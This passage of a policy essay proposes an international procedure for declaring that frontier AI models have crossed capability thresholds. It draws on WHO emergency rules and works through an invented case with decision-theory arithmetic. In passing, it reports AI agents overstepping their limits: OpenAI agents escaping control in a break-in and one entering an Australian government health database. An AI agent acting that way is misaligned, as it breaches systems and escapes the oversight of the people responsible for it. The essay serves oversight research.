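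The leaders' call of September 2026 comes closer to an emergency power, because its signatories want an institution that could convene states when capability thresholds are crossed, although the only consequence would be a meeting. The signatories did not say who would decide that a threshold had been crossed or how that decision would be reviewed. They did ask for mandatory testing before deployment, with "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland. If states did this, an official would have evidence that did not come solely from the developer.

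Neither the United States nor China had signed the call when the Dutch government published it on 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories could set up an institution without them and give every member a say, but it would have no right to evidence in the two countries that matter most. It might get some by following the EU's example. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore are all signatories, and together with the EU they could require outside testing of any model that a company wants to sell to them. This would not cover models that companies keep for internal use.

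The Bridgetown summit's formal outcome was mostly about AI capacity. Participants called for more investment in the Global South and proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that AI requires. This matters for emergency declarations because a country with its own evaluators and computers can test a released model itself and judge whether an official was justified in declaring, or not declaring, that a threshold had been crossed.

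### What the heads of AI companies proposed

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic made proposals at the same Security Council meeting as Bengio. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted international standards for measuring capabilities, a fast and accurate system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that would let states assess frontier capabilities for themselves.

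Altman's secure channels would solve part of the problem for states that don't develop AI, if every government could join. A power grid operator in Kenya could learn about a new kind of attack in time to fix its software. However, companies would still decide what to send unless states made reporting compulsory. Amodei's proposal goes further on this point, because a state that can assess a model's capabilities does not have to rely on the developer's account. In Xinhua's report of their remarks, neither man proposed giving anyone the authority to announce the result.

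### A flow chart for AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues have worked out in much more detail when an incident should become an international matter. They designed eight criteria, partly modelled on WHO's rules, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they often exclude military uses?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's weights, or did a developer lose control of a model?
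4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it in the top two of five levels of severity?
6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The assessor then chooses one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. A yes to the third question leads directly to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the WHO's list of diseases that governments must always report. They consider it justified for dangers that leave little time to act, are likely to do severe and irreversible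 harm, and are hard for any one organisation to see as a whole.

The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. An AI-assisted espionage campaign by a state was an easy case for escalation. Sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok were a harder case, because the harm from one image might look moderate on the scale. At the peak, users were generating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and the fourth question allowed the researchers to assess the images together.

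Other results are less reassuring. The researchers discarded the case of an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, although help with such weapons is a ground for immediate escalation. That may have been correct if nobody could show that AI contributed, but often only the developer will have the records needed to show it. They also escalated the deepfakes and a case of psychological harm from chatbots, even though neither reached the fourth level in any category of their written scale. The decisions seem sensible, but they relied on judgements that the scale did not capture, which is how WHO's committees became inconsistent.

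The researchers both wrote and applied the criteria, so the exercise doesn't show whether officials from rival governments would agree. States that adopted the criteria would still have to decide who applies them and who can challenge the result. Any government could apply the criteria using public information and then ask others to respond, which is an advantage for states that don't develop AI themselves.

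A larger limitation is that only an incident can trigger the procedure. It would probably have escalated the July break-in, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. It would have had nothing to assess when Astra crossed OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, because the company found the new ability in its own tests. A procedure for capability thresholds needs test results as a separate trigger.

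For continuous, worldwide harms, Gomez and colleagues propose that assessors watch for an abnormal change in a harm's rate, severity or distribution. If the harm's presence alone triggered escalation, the escalation would be permanent and governments would stop paying attention. Banks have the same difficulty with fraud, so they set a tolerable level of losses and respond when losses exceed it. Applied to AI capabilities, this approach would mean declaring an emergency when models' capabilities rise unexpectedly, not because models are still above an old threshold.

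### Proposals for states to act together

Scientists from China and Western countries have discussed emergency plans through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* suggests that national AI safety authorities meet and commit to registering models, reporting incidents, and agreeing on tripwires and contingency plans. A tripwire is a warning sign that sets off a response the authorities have already planned. The response could be very fast, because officials would do most of their arguing beforehand. But states without an AI safety authority could be left out of the meetings and depend on their neighbours for news.

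IDAIS also proposes that developers make a high-confidence safety case before deploying any model whose capabilities exceed a specified threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer and reduces the need for a sudden declaration after release. Someone would still have to decide whether the model exceeds the threshold and whether the case is good enough, and the developer could use the model internally while preparing its case.

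*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, favours a system centred on the United Nations, which would give every state a formal voice. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors came from Chinese companies including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. This suggests that at least some people in China's AI industry are willing to discuss international oversight.

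The report cites WHO's Emergency Committee as a model for joint intervention. The comparison overstates WHO's powers, since the committee only gives advice and WHO cannot enter a country without permission. States that wanted to intervene together in an AI company's work would need powers that no WHO body has. The report also criticises export controls and "technological blockades", so the United States would find the report harder to accept as a starting point.

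The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's figure, and require monitoring for those above 10^22. Crossing the higher threshold would violate the agreement, not just prompt a meeting. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforced these limits, so smaller states would gain protection but have less influence over how the agreement worked. The institute's researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

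Such drafts can still be useful if Chatham House is right that governments may move quickly on global AI rules only in a crisis. WHO's member states asked for a revision of the health regulations in 1995, eight years before SARS, so officials already had proposals to work from when the outbreak made governments willing to agree.

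## Choices that keep the power fast and make it answer to states without frontier AI

States that want an official to be able to declare that an AI capability threshold has been crossed must first agree on who can start the procedure, who decides, what follows a declaration and who checks the result. The evidence for any particular answer is limited to nine WHO declarations and a few procedures in other fields, so exact numbers of days or votes are starting points for negotiation.

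### Who may ask for a determination

The simplest rule is that only the official may open a case, so the official doesn't have to deal with weak or malicious requests. WHO works this way, but in 2014 this meant that no government could make its director-general, Margaret Chan, convene the Ebola experts during the 136 days she waited.

States could instead let the developer state request a declaration. Its officials can question the company, and people would take the request seriously because it goes against that state's commercial interest. But if nobody else could make a request, every declaration would depend on the government with the most to lose from one.

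Other governments sometimes have evidence of their own. On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A government in that position can share logs from its own computers without the developer's permission. But if any group of states can file requests, rival powers could recruit allies to file them against each other's companies.

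A workable compromise would let the official open a case alone, and let any five states from at least two regions demand a decision within 72 hours. Five is few enough that Barbados could find four partners in a day. A state could demand a decision alone if an AI agent had entered its systems. The official would have to give reasons for the decision but would not have to make a declaration.

If nearly all requests come from states friendly to one power and concern the other power's companies, five is too low. If no requests arrive during a year or two of rapid progress, governments probably lack the evidence to make them.

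### Who decides, and who can remove that person

One person can decide overnight whether to declare an emergency, and everyone knows whom to blame. A board would spread the responsibility, but one small enough to meet at a few hours' notice would leave out most states.

Appointing the official is the harder problem. If every state had an equal vote, a candidate could win with no support from the United States or China and then get no evidence from either. If both had a veto, they would favour somebody unlikely to embarrass them. The UN General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. A veto over the appointment could leave the post empty, but it does less harm than a veto over each finding, because an official already in office can still act against either country.

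States could soften the veto by letting each developer state strike one name from a shortlist of five. All states would then elect someone from the remaining names. A deputy would take over automatically if the post became vacant.

The independent panel on COVID-19 proposed a single term for WHO's Director-General. The same limit would suit an AI official, provided that states could remove the official for misconduct. A two-thirds vote of all states seems a reasonable bar for removal. An honest finding that later proved wrong should not count as misconduct, or developer states could threaten the official with dismissal during every case. A government that funds much of the budget can exert similar pressure, so states should also cap the share that any one government pays.

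Outsiders would have reason to suspect bias if the official kept making findings about one developer state's companies and none about the other's, even though independent tests showed that their models had similar abilities.

### How much say the developer state gets

Requiring the developer state's agreement would secure its cooperation afterwards but give it a veto. Merely telling its government would be fastest, but the official might then announce a mistake that the government could have corrected in an hour, such as a result from the wrong version of a model. Two days of consultation would catch errors of that kind, and the delay matters little at the current pace of progress.

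The United States has argued for giving the affected government less protection than this. According to Syam (2024), in *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness*, it proposed several changes to speed up WHO's procedure, including dropping the 48-hour consultation and sharing governments' information unless they objected. It also wanted WHO to act on outside reports without first asking the government concerned to verify them, and to tell all states about a possible emergency before the experts met. States adopted none of these proposals.

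The negotiators presumably expected the next emergency to begin outside the United States. An AI emergency could well begin there, and other governments could then quote the United States' own proposals back to it. An American diplomat could fairly answer that model test results contain more trade secrets than an outbreak report.

The consultation also needs a rule for governments that withhold evidence. The official could decide using the other available evidence and say publicly that the developer or its government had refused to supply test results. WHO's Review Committee rejected a comparable rule about refusing WHO's help, partly because a health ministry may need many approvals before it can reply. That reason is weaker here because the US and Chinese governments are better staffed than most health ministries. But a refusal isn't proof of danger, and treating it as proof might make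 a developer state leave the scheme.

A developer could abuse the 48-hour consultation by releasing its model before a declaration could prevent it. The developer should have to hold any release until the period ends, and a breach would be easy to spot.

### The committee and its dissents

WHO's Director-General picks new advisers for each event. A standing committee would suit AI better, because its members could sign confidentiality agreements and learn the tests beforehand. But a permanent group can grow close to the companies it watches.

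Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access. The committee would need their knowledge, but including too many of them would attract the kind of suspicion that surrounded WHO's advisers on swine flu. States could require members to publish their interests and limit those with recent industry ties to a third of the seats.

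Members from many regions would also bring knowledge that the others lack. A November 2026 brief by the UN's scientific panel found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica. Safeguards that block a dangerous request in English may therefore fail in another language, and a committee of English and Chinese speakers might not think to check.

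Members who disagree should be able to publish a few paragraphs on the day of the decision, a simple form of Heath's forced dissent. Governments that dislike a declaration will quote the dissent, which may weaken the response, but hiding a split would mislead them about how certain the experts are. Years of unanimous advice would suggest that the official was choosing people who agree. If members from states without frontier AI kept dissenting together, the official would be consulting them but ignoring their advice.

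### What a declaration sets off

| Consequence | For | Against | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert to all states | It is cheap and needs no new powers | Some governments can do nothing with it | Governments stop reacting to alerts |
| Shared evidence | States can check the finding and protect themselves | Details may help attackers and rival developers | Companies send only what they have already published |
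| Recommended measures | The official can fit them to the case | Governments can ignore them | Few states adopt them, or many impose harsher ones |
| A binding halt | It can prevent harm that nobody could undo | It needs the developer state's consent and police | The developer state exempts its own companies |

An alert and a first set of evidence should go out automatically to every state at the same time. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Such deals are useful, but they let the two developer states warn each other while other states wait. The official could publish recommendations with the alert, as Tedros did for Ebola in May 2026.

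A binding international halt looks out of reach for now. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were on their way to the UN at the time to ask for oversight (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

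Governments that buy AI services could create a weaker version of this power without American consent. Mottley argued in Bridgetown that being able to stop using a model has to be "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports. President Macron of France wanted companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, before they could enter a market. Governments' contracts could let every buyer suspend the service without penalty once the official declares that a threshold has been crossed. No developer would change its plans for one contract with Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but it might if fifty governments' contracts had the same clause. The clause would not help against an attack by someone who had not signed such a contract.

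### When reviewers report, and what they can change

The main inquiry into WHO's handling of COVID-19 reported more than 15 months after the declaration. If progress continued at the rate METR estimated in October, the length of the tasks that AI models can finish would grow more than elevenfold in that time. By the end of such a slow review, hardly anyone would still be using the system that prompted the declaration.

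Reviewers of an AI declaration should report twice. The first report, due within 30 days, would cover only whether the evidence supported the finding. The second, due within 90 days, would also assess the measures and any delay. The first deadline is demanding but realistic, since three outsiders investigated the July 2026 break-in and published their findings in four weeks.

The first report should follow every declaration automatically. Any state could demand the second report, as any party can under the UN drug convention. A higher bar, such as a tenth of all states, would filter out frivolous requests, but a small country would then have to lobby about twenty governments during an emergency. Declarations will probably be rare enough for reviewers to manage without that filter.

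The reviewers' powers matter more than the deadline. A panel that can only publish a report is easy for states to accept and cannot slow the official down, but governments can be slow to act on its advice. WHO's reviewers have waited four years or longer for governments to act on some of theirs. A panel that can send the decision back has more influence, because the official must then decide again within days and answer each criticism in writing. A panel that can reverse the decision has real control, but it can also make a disastrous mistake of its own.

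Wrongly cancelling a declaration would usually do more harm than wrongly upholding one, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. The panel should therefore need only a simple majority to send a decision back but a two-thirds majority to reverse it, and the measures should stay in force until the panel votes.

The official should not choose the reviewers. States could each nominate one expert and draw the panel by lot for each case, reserving at least half the places for nominees from states without frontier AI. A lottery can produce a weak panel, so each nominee would first need to pass an agreed test of competence.

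If the reviewers never act, duties that impose little burden, such as reporting test results, can continue by default. Measures that keep a product off the market should lapse after about 30 days unless someone other than the official who made the declaration renews them. Repeated renewals with identical wording would show that nobody was reconsidering the measures, as would an official giving the same answer each time the panel sent a decision back.

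### When the official decides not to declare

If reviewers examined only declarations, almost all the complaints would come from developers, because a company hurt by a declaration knows about it and has lawyers, while people endangered by a missed declaration may never find out. A cautious official would soon learn that not declaring is safe for them. WHO's rules have this fault, because they do not clearly require the Director-General to explain a decision not to declare.

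When a refusal takes the form of silence, it has no obvious date. The request procedure solves this for cases that governments know about. If five states ask and 72 hours pass without a decision, the rules should treat the silence as a refusal that the states can challenge. The European Union has a much slower version. If one of its institutions has not defined its position within two months of being asked to act, the party that asked can, under certain conditions, go to court.

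For models that other governments have never heard of, the official should keep a log of each model assessed, the evidence seen and the reason for not declaring. Reviewers should read the whole log while it is short, because a small sample can miss every error. If the official declined to declare 40 times in a year and was wrong in 11 of those cases, reviewers who examined eight cases at random would miss all 11 errors about one time in 18.

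A panel that thinks a refusal was wrong could send the case back to the official with a 72-hour deadline. This would be better than letting the panel order a declaration, which would make the reviewers the real decision-makers, with hindsight but none of the official's experience. If the official refused again, two-thirds of the panel could issue an alert and share the evidence with all states, so exposed countries would be warned even without a declaration. Only the official could recommend measures.

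An official who expects criticism for not declaring an emergency will declare more often, and governments ignore alarms that come too frequently. It would help to review declarations as strictly as decisions not to declare, and to judge both on the evidence available at the time.

News that five governments had asked about a model would alarm its users before anyone had found anything wrong, so the request should stay confidential until the official decides. People might also read a refusal as proof that the model is safe. A published refusal should therefore name the threshold the official considered, so that nobody mistakes a finding about cyberattacks for one about biological weapons.

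The clearest evidence of failure would be a serious incident involving a model that does not appear in the log at all.

### What poorer states sought from WHO in return

Governments that accept faster emergency declarations will want to know what they get when one is made. Poorer states asked richer ones that question in the negotiations over the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR). They had historical reasons to be wary. Syam traces the Regulations to nineteenth-century agreements meant to protect trading powers from diseases originating in their colonies and other poor territories.

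Developed countries mainly wanted better surveillance, more information and stronger compliance, while developing countries wanted medicines and money. During COVID-19, Syam writes, countries quickly shared the genetic data that helped companies develop vaccines, but poorer countries got the vaccines late and in inadequate amounts.

The African Group and Bangladesh proposed a new Article 13A. Immediately after declaring an emergency, the Director-General would assess whether the necessary products were available and affordable, and recommend how to allocate them. Governments would relax patent rules and make manufacturers follow the allocation. The African Group also did not want the Regulations to require sharing of genetic data until a system for sharing the benefits was working, while the United States and the EU wanted governments to send such data with their outbreak reports. Neither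 side got what it asked for, and the argument over data moved to the talks on a pandemic treaty.

| What poorer states sought | What they got in 2024 | A possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equity as a principle | Article 3 commits states to promote equity and solidarity | Every state receives a warning at the same moment |
| Guaranteed access to health products | Article 13 tells WHO to "facilitate" access and work to remove barriers | Developers must give fixes and defensive help to hospitals, banks and power grids in every member state |
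| A new fund | Article 44 bis creates a mechanism to find and coordinate money, but no fund | A fund that pays for local testing and incident response, and releases money on a declaration |

Critics thought WHO was the wrong party to bear the main duties. Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, warn that the access clause could be a "poisoned chalice" for WHO, which has to work for equitable access without enough authority over patents, finance and technology transfer. States' own duties depend on their laws and available resources. The legal scholar David Fidler called those duties "weak, loophole-laden", as Ramakrishnan notes.

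Ramakrishnan nevertheless defends the amendments. Governments can now demand predictable help from WHO as a legal right rather than receive it as charity, and the Director-General must report to the Assembly on access and funding. This is a real gain, but the right to help does little good if WHO has nothing to distribute. The 2026 Ebola epidemic was a poor first test of the new rules, because there was no licensed vaccine against the Bundibugyo species.

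An AI official told to "facilitate access" would be in WHO's position. The duties should fall on the developers, which have the fixes and the models, and on the governments that can compel them. After a declaration about cyberattacks, for example, a developer could let defenders in every member state use the model under supervision to check their own software for weaknesses. Each user adds some risk of leaks or misuse, so a developer might reasonably offer to run the checks itself instead.

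According to allAfrica, Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which could provide the money. The leaders' call of September 2026, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks governments to give every region access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Neither proposal ties money to a declaration, though a state facing a sudden danger needs help within days.

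Poorer states also have less to bargain with than they had at WHO, where they could offer outbreak reports and virus samples. The test results for frontier AI belong to companies in other countries. Poorer states can still bargain with votes, customers and minerals. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records that, at the UN in September 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's prime minister linked AI infrastructure to minerals including cobalt. Withholding cobalt would probably hurt Congolese miners long before it slowed an AI company, so joint rules for buying AI services look more promising.

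### Governments without frontier AI disagree

Many states without frontier AI want a say in the rules. Mottley told the General Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention. The DRC's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries should not just receive standards they had little part in making (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

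Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that AI's risks "would be borne by all", so the choices "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". He also warned that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few states set the pace and held others back, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). A declaration could have that effect if it led a developer to restrict a model to trusted partners in rich countries, because Pakistan might then face attackers who had the model while its own defenders did not.

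Others are wary of any restrictions. Jahangir and Hendrix quote Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, as refusing "to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating AI in advance, and India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to shape its own AI industry.

Governments may vote differently from how they spoke once they see a draft. Still, the speeches make it unlikely that states without frontier AI would vote as a bloc for every declaration. Many governments are also new to the subject. According to allAfrica, Guterres counted 111 countries at the first Global Dialogue that had never taken part in a discussion on AI. A right to demand a review is of limited use to a ministry if none of its staff can understand the evidence.

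### Secrets, majorities and consent

Developer states have good reasons to resist giving foreign reviewers power over findings about their companies. Attackers can learn from test results what a model does well, and rivals can learn how to build one. A panel with members from dozens of countries would also attract spies. To reduce the risk, reviewers could examine the full evidence in confidential reading rooms on the developer's premises, take nothing away and send all states a summary. But governments would then have to trust the reviewers, so at least some reviewers must come from states that build no frontier AI.

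The two main developer states, China and the United States, disagree about international oversight. China does not oppose it within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), while Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China can more easily express openness while American companies attract most of the scrutiny, and it might change its position if asked to open a Chinese laboratory to inspectors.

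Another fear is that a political majority would overrule experts. About 190 governments could vote to restrict a company in which none of them has a stake, or to clear a dangerous model because they want to buy it. Habibi and colleagues see a related risk at WHO, that the new promises on equity could make the Regulations more political and interfere with their practical work. For AI, this is a good argument against letting an assembly vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a much weaker one against letting one state demand a review or reserving seats on an expert panel. Keeping governments out would not remove politics either, since WHO's experts weighed border closures in 2019 while formally advising on a medical definition.

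Supporters of a strong review reply that a review without power can only produce a report. WHO's history mostly supports them, though the reports on swine flu did make its committees more open. A middle course would let states start a review and experts decide it. The experts could send a decision back or, by a larger majority, reverse it. Assemblies would keep control of the rules, the budget and the appointment.

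The objection about consent is harder to answer. Many governments hold that no state should be bound by a decision it did not accept in advance, and the United States has now left WHO. A purely factual determination that leads to alerts and advice binds nobody directly. States could put anything stronger in an optional protocol that applied only to those that joined. But the developer states could stay out, and their companies would remain free to release a model that the official had just declared dangerous.

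Kayikwamba Wagner's complaint rests on the same principle of consent. The Congolese have not agreed to standards written elsewhere or to the risks from models built elsewhere. If consent protects the United States from an international official, it is hard to explain why it should give Congo no protection from an American or Chinese developer. A right to see the evidence and demand a review is much weaker than a right to consent, but a developer state could grant it without giving up control of its companies.

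## A worked example, from the first signal to the review

The company, model and events in this example are invented. Tessel, an AI company in a developer state, plans to release a new model in about four weeks. States have already agreed on a threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems and exploit them without human direction, which is close to OpenAI's definition of its "critical" level. The states have also appointed an official who can declare that a model has crossed the threshold. A standing committee advises the official, and a separate panel reviews the official's decisions.

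On day 0, Tessel's staff finish a test in which the model attacks ten well-defended practice systems and breaks into three. They can't yet tell whether the model worked out the attacks itself or relied on descriptions of the systems' flaws from its training data.

OpenAI faced similar uncertainty over Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced only that the company could not rule out the critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the crossing on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release to 3 September. If OpenAI had been required to report only confirmed crossings, an international official would have had at most two days' notice before the release. Tessel's duty starts when a company cannot rule out a crossing, which would have given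 the official almost four weeks.

### The timetable

Tessel has 24 hours to report. The official then consults its government for 48 hours, during which Tessel may not release the model.

| Day | What happens | What the official knows | What other states know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tessel's test ends | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Tessel reports to the official and its own government | The score and a short description of the test | Nothing |
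| 1–3 | The official consults the developer state | The test records and the government's corrections or objections | Nothing, unless somebody leaks the news |
| 3 | The official makes a provisional determination and alerts every state | The probability of a crossing is about 30% | Which threshold is at issue, how sure the official is and what kinds of system are exposed |
| 5 | The committee meets | The experts' advice and any dissents | The same, on the same day |
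| 8 | The official issues recommendations | The first results from outside testers | What to fix first and whom to ask for help |
| 30 | The review panel makes its first report | The panel's criticisms | Whether the evidence supported the determination |
| 90 | Remaining measures lapse unless the panel renews them | New test results and the panel's second report | Whether the measures continue, and why |

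Tessel and its government know more than anybody else for the first three days. Letting the government correct mistakes first means that a bank in Nairobi loses time it could have used to update its software.

The steps on days 3, 5 and 8 match WHO's timing in the Ebola outbreak of May 2026, with the laboratory confirmation on 15 May as day 1. An organisation with a practised procedure can therefore meet these deadlines, at least when the governments concerned don't object.

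The AI official's recommendations can also follow WHO's model. In WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), Tedros gave separate advice to the affected countries, their neighbours and all other countries, and asked all of them to report quarterly on what they had done. The AI official could likewise ask Tessel's government to check the company's safeguards, ask countries where the model runs in data centres to guard against theft, and ask all other countries to fix vulnerable software.

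The decision on day 90 needs new tests, because a model can change without a new release. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, had Anthropic's Mythos Preview attempt a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version of the same model completed it in six. With so few attempts, luck may explain part of the difference, but the later version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. These networks were undefended, so even a perfect score would not show that a model had crossed Tessel's threshold.

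### When the official should declare

On day 3 the official has to choose between two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real crossing. Declaring is a mistake only if the model has not crossed, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of not declaring is p × M. Declaring is therefore the better choice when

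p > F / (F + M).

If M is 20 and F is 4, the official should declare when p is above 4/24, or about 17%. In Tessel's case p is 30%, so the official should declare, even though the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. The expected loss is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from declaring and 0.3 × 20 = 6 from not declaring.

Other fields use the same rule. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) applies it to approving a production process. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to weather warnings and to Aesop's fable. They price the villagers' lost time at $60 and the sheep at $600, so the boy should have called for help whenever he thought there was at least a 10% chance of a wolf. Up to 90% of his alarms could then have been false.

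Quick review changes the answer because it reduces the harm from a false alarm. Suppose the harm of 4 builds up evenly until the measures lapse on day 90. If reviewers correct the mistake on day 20, the harm is only 4 × 20/90, or roughly 1. With F at 1, the official should declare when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. An official who can rely on quick correction is therefore justified in declaring earlier and on weaker evidence.

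This advantage shrinks if false alarms become frequent. An official who declares at a probability of 5% may be wrong most of the time, and governments that have ignored the last three alerts may ignore a real one. That loss of attention is part of the harm each false alarm does. If it raised F to 10, the official would need a probability above 33% to declare, and Tessel's case would no longer qualify.

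The effect could be even larger. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, people's willingness to act on warnings rises in step with the probability at which forecasters issue them. When precautions are cheap, the best probability at which to warn is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather service used for early warnings. With F at 4 and M at 20, their formula gives a threshold of 60%, which would rule out a declaration about Tessel.

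But that model assumes that forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% are equally common. Roulston and Smith find that when the event is rare and people have little patience with false alarms, raising the probability required for a warning reduces average costs by less than 5%, because near-certain forecasts hardly ever occur. Explaining the false alarms is probably better. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, note an argument that false alarms need not destroy trust if people understand why they happened. For Tessel, that means publishing the 30% with the alert, so that nobody takes it for a certainty.

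### What waiting for advice costs

The official could wait for the committee's advice before declaring. Suppose each day's delay does 2 units of harm if the danger is real. With p at 30%, the expected harm from five days of deliberation is 5 × 2 × 0.3 = 3 units.

The official would otherwise declare, so advice can help only by preventing a false alarm. Even perfect advice would save at most 0.7 × F on average, which is 2.8 when F is 4 and 0.7 when F is 1. Waiting five days would do slightly more harm than the advice could prevent in the first case, and far more in the second. With quick review, perfect advice would justify waiting little more than a day, so the committee meets after the determination.

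By this arithmetic, the 48-hour consultation is also hard to justify, because its expected harm is 1.2. If F is 1, that is more than the consultation could prevent even if it caught every mistake. The ban on releasing the model during those two days makes the consultation easier to justify, because an unreleased model can do less harm. If the ban reduced the daily harm from 2 to 0.5, the consultation's expected harm would fall to 0.3. Some harm would remain because thieves could still copy the model.

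Real advice is also far from perfect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test result should change a tester's mind. Suppose testers give Tessel's model 520 prompts and see no harmful response. If a dangerous model would respond harmfully to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable one half as often, this result lowers the probability of danger only from 30% to about 25%, so the official should still declare. If a dangerous model would respond harmfully to one prompt in 100, and an acceptable one again half as often, the probability falls to about 3%, and the official should not declare.

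Repeating a successful attack can be much more informative than running hundreds more prompts. By Kaur's method, if a test wrongly credits an incapable model with an attack one time in 20, reproducing the attack could raise the probability that the model is capable from 30% to about 90%. The committee should therefore ask outside testers to try the three break-ins again on new systems first.

### Who would dispute the figures

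The values for F, M and the daily harm from delay are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for an AI threshold, and the 30% would be a judgement. The daily harm can't stay at 2 for long, because ten days' delay would then do as much harm as never declaring. The rule depends only on the ratio of F to M, but people would disagree strongly about that ratio.

| Whose estimate | F | M | Declare when p is above |
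|---|---|---|---|
| The official | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| The official, with quick review | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Tessel, which fears losing its lead | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| A state with weak cyber defences | 4 | 40 | 9% |
| A state that wants the model for its own defence | 8 | 20 | 29% |

At 30%, only Tessel's figures would rule out a declaration. At 20%, the state that wants the model for defence would also object.

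*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about thresholds for audits, since some people will tolerate needless audits more readily than dangerous systems going unaudited. A false alarm can do more than commercial harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. A mistaken declaration could deprive a hospital's security staff of a useful tool.

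Economou and colleagues argue that an agency is "on shaky ground" if it cannot quantify the losses behind its warnings and let outsiders examine them. The AI official should publish F and M before a case arises, when states don't know whose company the figures will affect. States that build no frontier AI could then argue for a higher M in general, which is easier than disputing one model's test results in a hurry.

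### If the developer state refuses to agree

In this version, Tessel's government says on day 3 that the test was flawed and forbids the company to hand over any more records.

If the rules required the government's consent, the case would end there, and other states might never hear of it. If the procedure were copied from WHO's, the committee would have to meet before the official could declare an emergency. If it met on day 5, the two-day delay would add an expected loss of 1.2. Under Tessel's timetable, the official can still declare an emergency on day 3 and state publicly that the government withheld evidence.

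The official must then rely on what Tessel sent on day 1. If that was only a score and a short description, the official might put the probability at 20%. That is enough if F is 4. But a public quarrel with a powerful government could double F to 8, which would raise the required probability to 29%. States should therefore require the full test records in the first report, before the government can object.

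After a declaration, other states can fix their software and suspend the service if their contracts allow it. If the official gives in and does not declare, those states depend on the review panel finding the case in the official's log.

A developer state can also restrict a model without consulting anyone abroad. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop distributing certain advanced models to foreign users without a licence. The company withdrew Fable 5 from public availability and halted the wider rollout of Mythos 5, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially all new deployments by frontier developers, but it still thought governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

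Foreign users lost access to the models, but their governments had no right to see the evidence behind the order. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI governance is partly about who gets early warning, who can take part in evaluation and who has time to prepare. The order gave other countries no right to any of these. Under an international declaration, they would at least receive the alert and a summary of the evidence.

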